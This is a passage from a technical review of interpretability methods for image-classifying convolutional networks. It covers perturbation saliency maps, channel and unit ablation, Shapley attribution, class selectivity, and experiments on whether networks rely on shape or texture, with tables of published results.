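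| Method | Drop, VGG-16 | Drop, ResNet-50 | Share on object, ResNet-50 | Seconds per image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 49.5% | 35.8% | 60.1% | 0.02 |
| Score-CAM | 39.8% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 18.2 |
| RISE | 39.6% | 39.8% | 32.9% | 26.1 |
| Extremal perturbation | 43.9% | 39.4% | 63.2% | 78.4 |
| SISE | 38.4% | 30.9% | 66.1% | 9.2 |

SISE has the smallest drop on both networks, but on VGG-16 it leads RISE by only 1.2 percentage points. Score-CAM's large advantage over Grad-CAM on VGG-16 almost disappears on ResNet-50. Using several layers doesn't by itself produce a small drop, since FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers, had a drop of 66.0% on ResNet-50. SISE differs from RISE in its choice of masks, its correction for mask size and its fusion step, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. When Sattarzadeh and colleagues made the gradient threshold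 stricter, the time on ResNet-50 fell from 9.2 to 2.2 seconds and the drop increased only from 30.9% to 31.5%, so most of the discarded maps contributed little.

### Covered images are unusual images

All these methods produce images unlike those on which the network was trained. If a grey square covers part of a photograph, the score may fall because of the square itself and not because of what it hides. The replacement can also create evidence for another class. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier.

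Blurring creates fewer sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore use a constant value for deletion and a blurred image only for insertion. On VGG-16, they report an insertion score of 0.615 for Grad-CAM, while Wang and colleagues, who replaced pixels with constant values, report 0.357. The studies also used different numbers of photographs, but the choice between blur and constant values is the more likely cause of such a large gap.

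Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated how much of the damage comes from the blurring itself. They measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they blurred an increasing share of each ImageNet photograph. Let $F$ be the total loss of accuracy when they blurred the most important pixels first, and $U$ the total loss when they blurred the least important first. Both losses include the effect of missing information and the effect of artefacts, meaning harm from the image's unnatural appearance.

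The artefact part of $U$ cannot exceed $U$. But the most important pixels may form shapes that cause more artefacts than the least important ones do. To measure this difference, Brocki and Chung repeated the experiment with masks that belonged to other photographs, shifted by random amounts. These masks carry no information about which pixels matter in the new photograph, so any difference between the two losses, $F^s - U^s$, should come from artefacts. The artefact part of $F$ is then at most about

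$$\delta = U + F^s - U^s.$$

In a made-up example where $F = 10$, $U = 2$, $F^s = 6$ and $U^s = 5$, $\delta = 3$ and missing information accounts for between 7 and 10 of the loss. In Brocki and Chung's experiment, $\delta$ was small enough to rank four gradient methods, all of which did better than a random order of pixels.

This is a good reply for comparisons averaged over many photographs, at least with blurring on ResNet-50, but it does not show that any particular heatmap is free of artefacts. The estimate also assumes that artefacts are not specific to one image. That assumption is false for masks optimised on a single photograph, which have artefacts specific to that photograph, such as the swirls along the rim of the cup.

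## Changing internal features: switching off channels and units

Covering a cow's head in a photograph removes everything the network computes from the head, so researchers cannot tell from the fall in the "cow" score which features mattered. They can instead leave the photograph unchanged and switch off channels inside the network.

### Removing one channel at a time

The usual ablation sets channel $k$ of one layer to zero at every position and runs the remaining layers as before. The channel's effect on class $c$ is the difference between the two scores:

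$$\Delta_k^c(x) = s_c(x) - s_c(x \mid A_k = 0).$$

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses such ablations to weight the channels of a heatmap, whereas Grad-CAM uses gradients. Ablation can measure a channel's effect even where the score has levelled off and the gradient is zero, but each ablation requires a forward pass. It offers little benefit on ResNet-50, because the score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps and removing a channel lowers it by exactly the amount that the gradient predicts. Desai (2020) reports almost the same performance for the two methods on that network. They can disagree on VGG-16, with its fully connected layers.

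Switching off one channel at a time fails to show that a channel matters when another channel can replace it. Suppose that three channels have activations $a_1 = a_2 = a_3 = 1$ and that the class score is $\max(a_1, a_2) + a_3$. Setting either $a_1$ or $a_2$ to zero leaves the score at 2, but setting both to zero lowers it to 1.

| Channels removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
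| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Judged one at a time, channels 1 and 2 look useless, yet half of the score depends on having at least one of them.

### CHIP: random gates and a linear model

To take combinations into account, Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, switched off many channels at once. They adapted LIME, a 2016 method by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues that hides random patches of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. CHIP does this with the channels of one layer:

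1. Place a gate $d_k$ after each channel. A gate of 1 lets the channel through and a gate of 0 replaces it with zeros. All other layers stay intact.
2. Draw the number of open gates at random, then choose at random which gates to open.
3. Run a photograph $x_s$ through the network with gate setting $d_n$. Record the probability $g_c(x_s, d_n)$ of each class, and the average $z_k$ of each channel's map after its gate.
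4. For each class, find one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the averages predicts the recorded probabilities.

The weights $w_c$ for class $c$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_n h(d_n) \sum_s p_c(x_s)\,\big[\,w_c \cdot z_{s,n} - g_c(x_s, d_n)\,\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_{c,k}| .$$

The expression in square brackets is the error of the linear prediction. The factor $p_c(x_s)$ is the probability that the intact network assigns to the class, so photographs with a high probability of "cow" dominate the fit for that class. The factor $h(d) = e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, where $m$ is the number of closed gates, gives more influence to networks close to the intact one. If $\sigma^2$ were 100, $h(d)$ would be 0.90 for a network with 10 closed gates and 0.08 for one with 256. The last term penalises every non-zero weight, so the fit keeps only channels that noticeably improve the prediction.

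Cui and colleagues used about 100 gate settings for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, which gave around 100 million perturbed versions of the same trained VGG16. Once the channel weights are known, CHIP can explain a new photograph without further perturbation, because the heatmap is the weighted sum of the photograph's feature maps, $\sum_k w_{c,k} A_k$. CHIP uses a single set of channel weights for each class, whereas Grad-CAM computes new ones for every photograph.

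A variant called Refined CHIP multiplies the map from the first convolutional layer by the map from the last, position by position. As in SISE, the early map can add detail only where the later map also has high values.

Cui and colleagues evaluated the maps on ImageNet images from the ILSVRC 2015 validation set. They drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with a hand-drawn box for the same image. The top-1 error considers only the network's first guess at the class, and the top-5 error considers its first five.

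| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 61.11% | 51.43% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.47% | 46.35% |
| CHIP | 51.45% | 40.16% |

An answer is correct only if both the class and the box are right. VGG16's first guess names the wrong class for 30.12% of the images, so bad boxes account for about 21 points of CHIP's top-1 error and 26 points of Grad-CAM's. CHIP is clearly better than Grad-CAM at finding objects, but this does not test faithfulness, since a network may rely on the background. The results also depend on the brightness threshold used to draw the box, which Cui and colleagues tuned separately for each method to get the best localisation. The rest of their evidence is example pictures and comparisons of weights. They could have tested faithfulness directly by using their gates to close the channels with the largest weights on new photographs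 and checking whether the probability fell as predicted.

They also fitted weights at VGG16's five pooling layers. At the first layer, the map for a cat showed edges and textures, and at the fourth, the map for a dog showed eyes and ears. In photographs of zebras among other animals, CHIP highlighted the zebras at all five layers, more clearly at deeper ones. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the background at the layers before the last.

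These pictures are better evidence about shallow layers than Relevance-CAM's, because CHIP does not adjust its weights for each photograph. They still do not show that the first layers contain a zebra detector, since a channel that detects stripes would be enough to produce them. At the last convolutional layer, Cui and colleagues found that bullfrogs and tree frogs share several of their most important channels, while tree frogs and zebras share hardly any.

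CHIP's linear model also cannot represent two channels that can substitute for each other, and fitting it to more perturbed networks would not change that. In the three-channel example, if all eight gate settings count equally and there is no sparsity penalty, the best weights are 0.625, 0.625 and 1.125. Under this model, closing channel 1 always reduces the output by 0.625. The true reduction is 0 while channel 2 is open and 1 once it is closed.

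### Sharing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a principled way to share credit among channels. Starting with all channels off, it switches them on one at a time in random order and averages how much each one changes the score when it is added. Channel 1 comes before channel 2 in half of all orders and then adds 1. In the other half it adds nothing, so its value is 0.5. Channel 2 also gets 0.5, and channel 3 gets 1 because it always adds 1. The values sum to the full score of 2.

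Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to entire networks. If $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ work, the value of channel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a random order and $S_\pi^i$ contains the channels before $i$ in that order. This is the only division of the total that gives nothing to channels that never matter, gives equal shares to interchangeable channels, and adds up correctly when the performance measure is itself a sum.

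Calculating the values exactly would require testing every subset of channels, which is impossible for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders for removing channels. They skipped the stages where too few channels remained for the network to work, and used most samples on channels whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, but removing 20 random filters made no difference.

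Since $V$ was accuracy over all classes, the network needs these filters in general, but they do not necessarily separate cows from sheep. Other choices of $V$ can be used to find filters responsible for other behavior. For instance, in a network that classified gender from photographs of faces, Ghorbani and Zou found the few filters most responsible for worse results on Black women, and removing them reduced the disparity.

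Shapley values also discard information, because one number per channel cannot show whether two channels back each other up or each add to the score separately. The score $0.5a_1 + 0.5a_2 + a_3$ gives the same values as the earlier example (0.5, 0.5 and 1), but here removing channel 1 alone does reduce the score.

### Zeros, averages and unfamiliar states

Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 on every photograph and later layers have adjusted to that value. Setting the activation to zero could ruin every prediction, even though the channel cannot help distinguish one photograph from another. Ghorbani and Zou avoid this problem by fixing each removed filter at its average output, which would leave the constant channel unchanged.

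Replacing a channel's activations with their average causes a different problem, because the average can be a value that never occurs. If a channel for beaks has an activation of 10 on 5% of photographs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared replacement with averages and with zeros in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. As they removed more channels, using averages did significantly more damage than using zeros. A likely reason is that channels are often zero after a ReLU but rarely all weakly active at once.

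An ablation can therefore show that a network uses a channel, meaning that the output of its later layers changes when the channel is removed. Because the altered activations may never occur in the intact network, an ablation cannot show how much the channel's natural variation between photographs influences decisions. This concern grows with the number of channels removed. CHIP closes half of the gates on average, so it matters how strongly $h$ favours networks close to the intact one.

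### The smallest set of channels that is enough

Fong and colleagues applied their extremal perturbations to channels as well as pixels. In a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, they multiplied each channel by a mask value between 0 and 1 and searched for the $a$ channels that gave the highest class score when only those were kept. They repeated this for values of $a$ from 1 to 528 and took the smallest that matched the intact network's score. Ten channels were enough for a photograph of an Ibizan hound, 25 for one of a Leonberg dog and 35 for one of a bighorn sheep.

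Averaging the masks over all validation images of a class identifies the channels that the search selects most consistently. Channel 466 ranked first for chickadees and channel 124 for African elephants, and pictures generated from these channels resembled the animals.

The small numbers show that a few channels can be sufficient, but the other 500 are not necessarily idle. In the three-channel example, channels 1 and 3 reach the full score of 2, and so do channels 2 and 3. The search would return only one of these pairs, leaving out a channel that works equally well. Some of the removed channels may also have lowered the class's score.

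### One perturbation for a whole class

Wu, Su and colleagues, in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, argue that switching off channels separately ignores how they work together, and that trying all combinations would take too long. Their method, Attacking for Interpretability, uses the image to suppress features inside the network. It looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that, subtracted from every photograph of a class, makes the network stop recognising the class. The search minimises

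$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,s_c(x_i - \delta) + s_c(t(x_i - \delta))\,\big] + \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert_1 ,$$

where $t$ adds slight noise and rotates the image by up to 5 degrees. The last term keeps the pattern small. The transformed copies are there to prevent the pattern from exploiting fragile features that a small rotation would destroy anyway.

Wu and colleagues then measure how far each internal activation falls, averaged over the photographs. They ignore activations that rise and add up the falls within each channel to get the channel's importance for the class. For 100 ImageNet classes, subtracting the patterns reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 87.7% to 9.7%, and the results for GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were similar.

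To check the importance scores, the researchers combined each layer's feature maps, weighted by their scores, and trained a small network on the result to tell the class from all others. For ResNet-50, this network was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 89.0% when the scores came from averaged gradients. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 98.3% and 83.8%. This shows that the selected channels contain information about the class, but not that the original networks use it.

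A fall in activation doesn't prove that a channel contributed to the decision, either. If the pattern lowers a brightness channel by 3 and a fur channel by 1, the brightness channel appears three times as important, even if only the fur channel affects the class score. To find out which channels affect the score, researchers would have to lower each one directly.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing whether networks use a concept by adding and deleting pieces of images. They cut photographs into segments, grouped similar segments into concepts, and ranked the concepts by importance. Adding the top five concepts to a blank image restored over 74% of the original accuracy on all three networks, and deleting the top five from a photograph removed over 45%. These changes were larger than with the gradient-based ranking. They also found that ResNet-50 linked zebras to banded texture, but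 aprons to women and ping-pong balls to Asian people.

### Leaving out a whole layer

In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) changes the network so that its classifier uses features from every layer instead of only the last. A small additional network gives each layer a weight that depends on the image, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of the layers' features. These weights are meant to show how much each layer contributes. To test this, Vessio removed one layer's features from the sum at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell.

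On CIFAR-10, with three convolutional stages, the average rank correlation between LAYA's weights and these falls was 0.83. Gradient times activation reached 0.90 on the same network, and so did a single set of weights applied to every image. Adapting the weights to each image therefore did not make them more faithful, probably because the last stage almost always dominated. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the network had three fully connected layers. There, gradient times activation reached 0.90, LAYA 0.86 and fixed weights 0.26.

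Removing a layer's features from the sum leaves the layer running, so the first stage still feeds the second, and the second feeds the third. If leaving out the first stage's features changes nothing, the classifier does not directly use that stage's edges and colours, but the last stage may depend on them entirely.

### Do class-selective units matter?

Many studies choose units to examine because they respond strongly to one class or object. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units are also the important ones. For each unit they calculated

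$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on the others. A unit that averages 3 on cows and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage switching off a unit caused. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so selective channels tended to matter less than unselective ones. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels also showed no sign of mattering more.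 Morcos and colleagues concluded that analysing highly selective units may be misleading, though they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. A loss of that size in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

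For more than half of the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Part of this could be chance, since the worst of 365 class results will look bad even for an unimportant unit. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found smaller worst-class losses. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much its removal lowers overall accuracy, but removing more selective units did cause larger losses in the worst-affected class.

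The class most harmed by removing a unit is not necessarily the one the unit is most selective for, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict which class each unit's removal would harm most. When given selectivity as an input, the classifier was right 38% of the time on two other networks, which is far above chance for 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

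Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images, then measured how removing groups of them affected accuracy on new images. Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units for "ski resort" as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

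| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against the rest (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across classes. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. Detectors for snow and trees therefore do affect the network's choice of "ski resort", which the labels had left open. The units that matched a visual concept best tended to be important for many classes, as one would expect if they detect parts that several kinds of scene share.

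Such units can have low class selectivity. In a network with ten classes, a unit that fires equally on five of them and never on the others has a selectivity of only 0.38, although it could be an excellent detector of fur. The results of Morcos and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Bau and colleagues.

Which units matter for which class also depends on the network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes removing each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer of 20 networks. In some networks, the damage to a given class came mainly from removing a few units, while in others it was spread more evenly across units. Training can change this too. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the channels in AlexNet's fifth layer during training (dropout), removing any single unit afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most.

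Leavitt and Morcos raised the more basic objection that ablation cannot show whether a network has to learn selective units, because the other units in the tested network learned to work alongside the missing one. Redundancy can also hide a selective unit's importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study in which removing several units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, though removing single units had not.

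Leavitt and Morcos therefore added the average selectivity of all units, multiplied by an adjustable factor, to the training loss, so that gradient descent would lower or raise selectivity depending on the factor's sign. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering ResNet18's average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 increased accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the added term. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Even small increases in selectivity reduced accuracy, and at the strongest setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

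The penalty might have only shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Doimo and colleagues saw classes separate in those layers, so some directions near the output may have to be class-selective even if single units are not.

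The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with few class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. Removing the bed unit from Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet makes it worse at recognizing bedrooms, even if another AlexNet could have learned to recognize them without such a unit.

Later work suggests that selective units matter most early in training. Ranadive (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that they appear within the first few passes through the training data and then become much rarer, though some remain. Removing single units showed that the selective ones were important during this early phase. Suppressing selectivity early interfered with training, while suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Leavitt and Morcos's networks, which trained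 well under a penalty on selectivity, unless the strength of the penalty or the choice of network explains the difference. Ranadive suggests that the selective units in a trained network are left over from early training. If so, a unit that can now be removed without effect may still have helped the network learn.

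## Controlled images: do networks rely on edges, textures or shapes?

Removing one unit from an AlexNet made the network much worse at recognising bedrooms, but that experiment could not show whether the unit responds to the outline of a bed or to the texture of bedclothes, because photographs of beds nearly always contain both. To separate them, researchers make images in which shape and texture vary independently. These images also test the last step of the textbook visual hierarchy, in which parts combine into the shapes of whole objects.

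### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four networks on images from 16 categories, such as cat, clock and bicycle. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a drawing because drawings are unfamiliar, so this result is weak evidence about whether networks use shape.

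The researchers' main experiment used style transfer, which adjusts an image until it matches one photograph in where features occur and another only in which features tend to occur together. ResNet-50 classified one such image, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant with 64% probability. The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images. They counted only the answers that named either the shape's category or the texture's, and calculated the share that followed the shape.

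| Observer | Share of answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images followed the shape in 81% of its answers. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training images and is not built into the architecture. The stylised network was also more accurate under most distortions, such as added noise, though not under blur.

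### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use global shape. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters, so each position in the last feature map depends only on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The score for each class is the average of the evidence from all patches, regardless of where they lie in the image.

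The table shows how often Geirhos and colleagues found the correct label among a network's five best guesses. They tested each network on the same kind of image it was trained on.

| Network | Widest patch | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

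A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a standard image, but patches of this size are enough to reach most of ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They are much less useful on stylised images, so ResNet-50's large advantage there must come from structure that extends beyond 33 pixels.

The patches that contribute most to a BagNet's classification are often not textures in the everyday sense. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their text. They also use fingers against a greenish background as evidence for a tench, because photos of the fish often show an angler holding it.

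BagNets show that local features are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks work the same way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge hid widely spaced squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If the squares are far enough apart, hiding them all lowers a BagNet's score by the sum of the separate drops. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated further from this pattern, so they combine distant parts of the image more.

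Even so, ResNet-50 depends heavily on the same patches as a BagNet. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that BagNet-17's heatmap ranked highest, about an eighth of the image, and ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26. When they instead hid squares chosen by four attribution methods with full access to ResNet-50, the average fell no lower than 0.38.

### Removing one property at a time

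Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that cue-conflict images favour texture. The transferred texture includes colour and fragments of outline, and it fills the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have prompted them to attend to shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for the point about the background in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. When they removed the texture outside the object, measured shape preference rose substantially across 86 networks.

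Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one property at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the blocks. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and colour by converting the image to grey. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

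| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. A modern training recipe, with longer training and more varied image alterations, brought ResNet-50 close to ConvNeXt. Much of the difference between older and newer networks therefore comes from training. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Even on ImageNet, the network depended unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras.

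Cue-conflict experiments measure whether texture or shape wins when they disagree, while suppression experiments measure how well the network does without one of them, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a matching texture adds 3 to a class's score, a matching shape adds 2, and the network picks the highest-scoring class if its score exceeds 1. In a cue-conflict image, the texture's class always wins by 3 to 2, so the network appears to ignore shape. In an ordinary photograph, the correct class scores 5. Removing the texture leaves 2 and removing the shape leaves 3, both above 1, so the network still gives the right answer and appears to depend on neither.

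One difficulty with suppression is that the manipulations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also does damage by creating artificial edges between blocks. When they drew only the block edges of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto an intact photograph, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% after a real shuffle, so the edges could account for about half of its loss. ConvNeXt V2, a later version of ConvNeXt, kept 91% with the edges alone and 35% after a real shuffle, so the edges matter much less for that model.

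Shuffling damages local features as well as rearranging them. The blocks of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single block. Nearly all the others contain a seam, which can cut through a beak or a finger. We would therefore expect a network that works much like BagNet-33 to do much worse on these shuffled images.

### Replies from 2026

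Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare manipulations that do equal damage. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a manipulation is

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

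For example, if blurring reduces $J$ from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage is 0.4, and a fair comparison uses a disruption of shape that causes the same damage.

Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. When blurring and shape disruption damaged the images to a similar degree, all five lost more accuracy from blurring. The team concludes that the networks rely more on texture, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' 2025 conclusion. However, Jiang's team also changed the manipulations, replacing shuffling with a smooth warping that creates no seams, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, that kind of blur removes more texture than the filter does but also more shape. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal comes from matching the damage.

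In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both the original images and the scoring method. When networks could choose among all ImageNet classes, they named the correct shape for only 4% of cue-conflict images and the correct texture for 21%. The share of shape answers doesn't show how low these figures are, since a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

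Kim and colleagues made images that show either a pure shape, such as an hourglass, or a pure texture, such as the surface of a strawberry. They scored each answer by the reciprocal of the correct class's rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second). Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score on this test, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. ResNet-50 can therefore use either property alone about equally well. The test does not show which property the network would favor when the two conflict, and its shapes and textures come from different classes.

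The dispute is partly about what counts as a texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as one, although each bottle has a shape. Most of the results fit a simpler description, that the networks depend on detail that is intact across a few dozen pixels. Shuffling cuts through that detail and blurring smears it, while smooth warping may leave more of it recognisable. On this reading, "texture" and "local shape" are partly two names for the same evidence.

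### Information that a network holds but does not use

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what networks learn when several properties could each give the right answer. They made images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one property while the other two varied independently. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its upper layers to identify the other two properties.

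All three properties could be decoded even from untrained networks, colour most easily, then shape, then texture. Training a network to name one property made that property more decodable and the other two less so, but both could still be decoded at above-chance rates. The same may be true of networks trained on photographs. Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier study in which shape was more decodable than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network, even though such networks tend to classify images by texture.

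In another experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, as when every triangle is red. The networks mainly represented one of the two, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matches how easily each property could be decoded before training. Sometimes the other property became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. Shape's advantage over texture in these simple drawings is further evidence that convolutional networks do not always favour texture.

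Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network relies on an easy feature over a more reliable one, this time with strings of 32 zeros and ones and a small fully connected network. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, so neither value is informative alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. To measure how much the network used each feature, they made the other one uninformative at test time and checked how well the network did.

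The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time. The easy feature was also decodable when it was useless for the task, whereas the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it. A similar effect could explain why networks learn local patches before, or instead of, global shape, but this experiment used neither images nor convolutions.

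### How far the visual hierarchy extends

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of global shape, since even people keep 96.5% of their accuracy when the photographs are cut into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled. Doshi and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets a pair right only if it recognises both animals, so a network that ignored the arrangement would fail because it would give the same answer twice. With nine possible animals, guessing succeeds on about 1% of pairs.

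BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. ResNet-50 therefore uses the global arrangement to some extent, but much less than the best vision transformers do. One transformer trained to match images with text scored 77.8%. Another of similar size and ImageNet accuracy, trained only on labels, scored 23.6%, so training makes a large difference here, as it does with texture. The pictures look like paintings, which may have put ResNet-50 at a further disadvantage.

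Training on stylised images hardly changed this score, although it greatly increased the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images. This suggests that stylised training mainly teaches a network to ignore surface texture, and that the network still relies largely on local evidence. Doshi and colleagues also compared activations layer by layer. Even in the last layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal.

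The evidence supports the early and middle stages of the visual hierarchy. Curve detectors combine shorter curves into longer ones, and accuracy rises steadily as patches grow from 9 to 33 pixels, which shows that larger and more complex features carry additional information about the class. The final step, from parts to the shape of a whole object, is at best weak in a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ConvNeXt tolerates shuffled blocks, but this does not show that it takes the final step, because a network can also tolerate shuffling by ignoring how the blocks are arranged. A late unit that responds to whole dogs in varied poses may need only fur, an eye and a nose, in almost any arrangement.

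## Testing the explanations: where attributions fail

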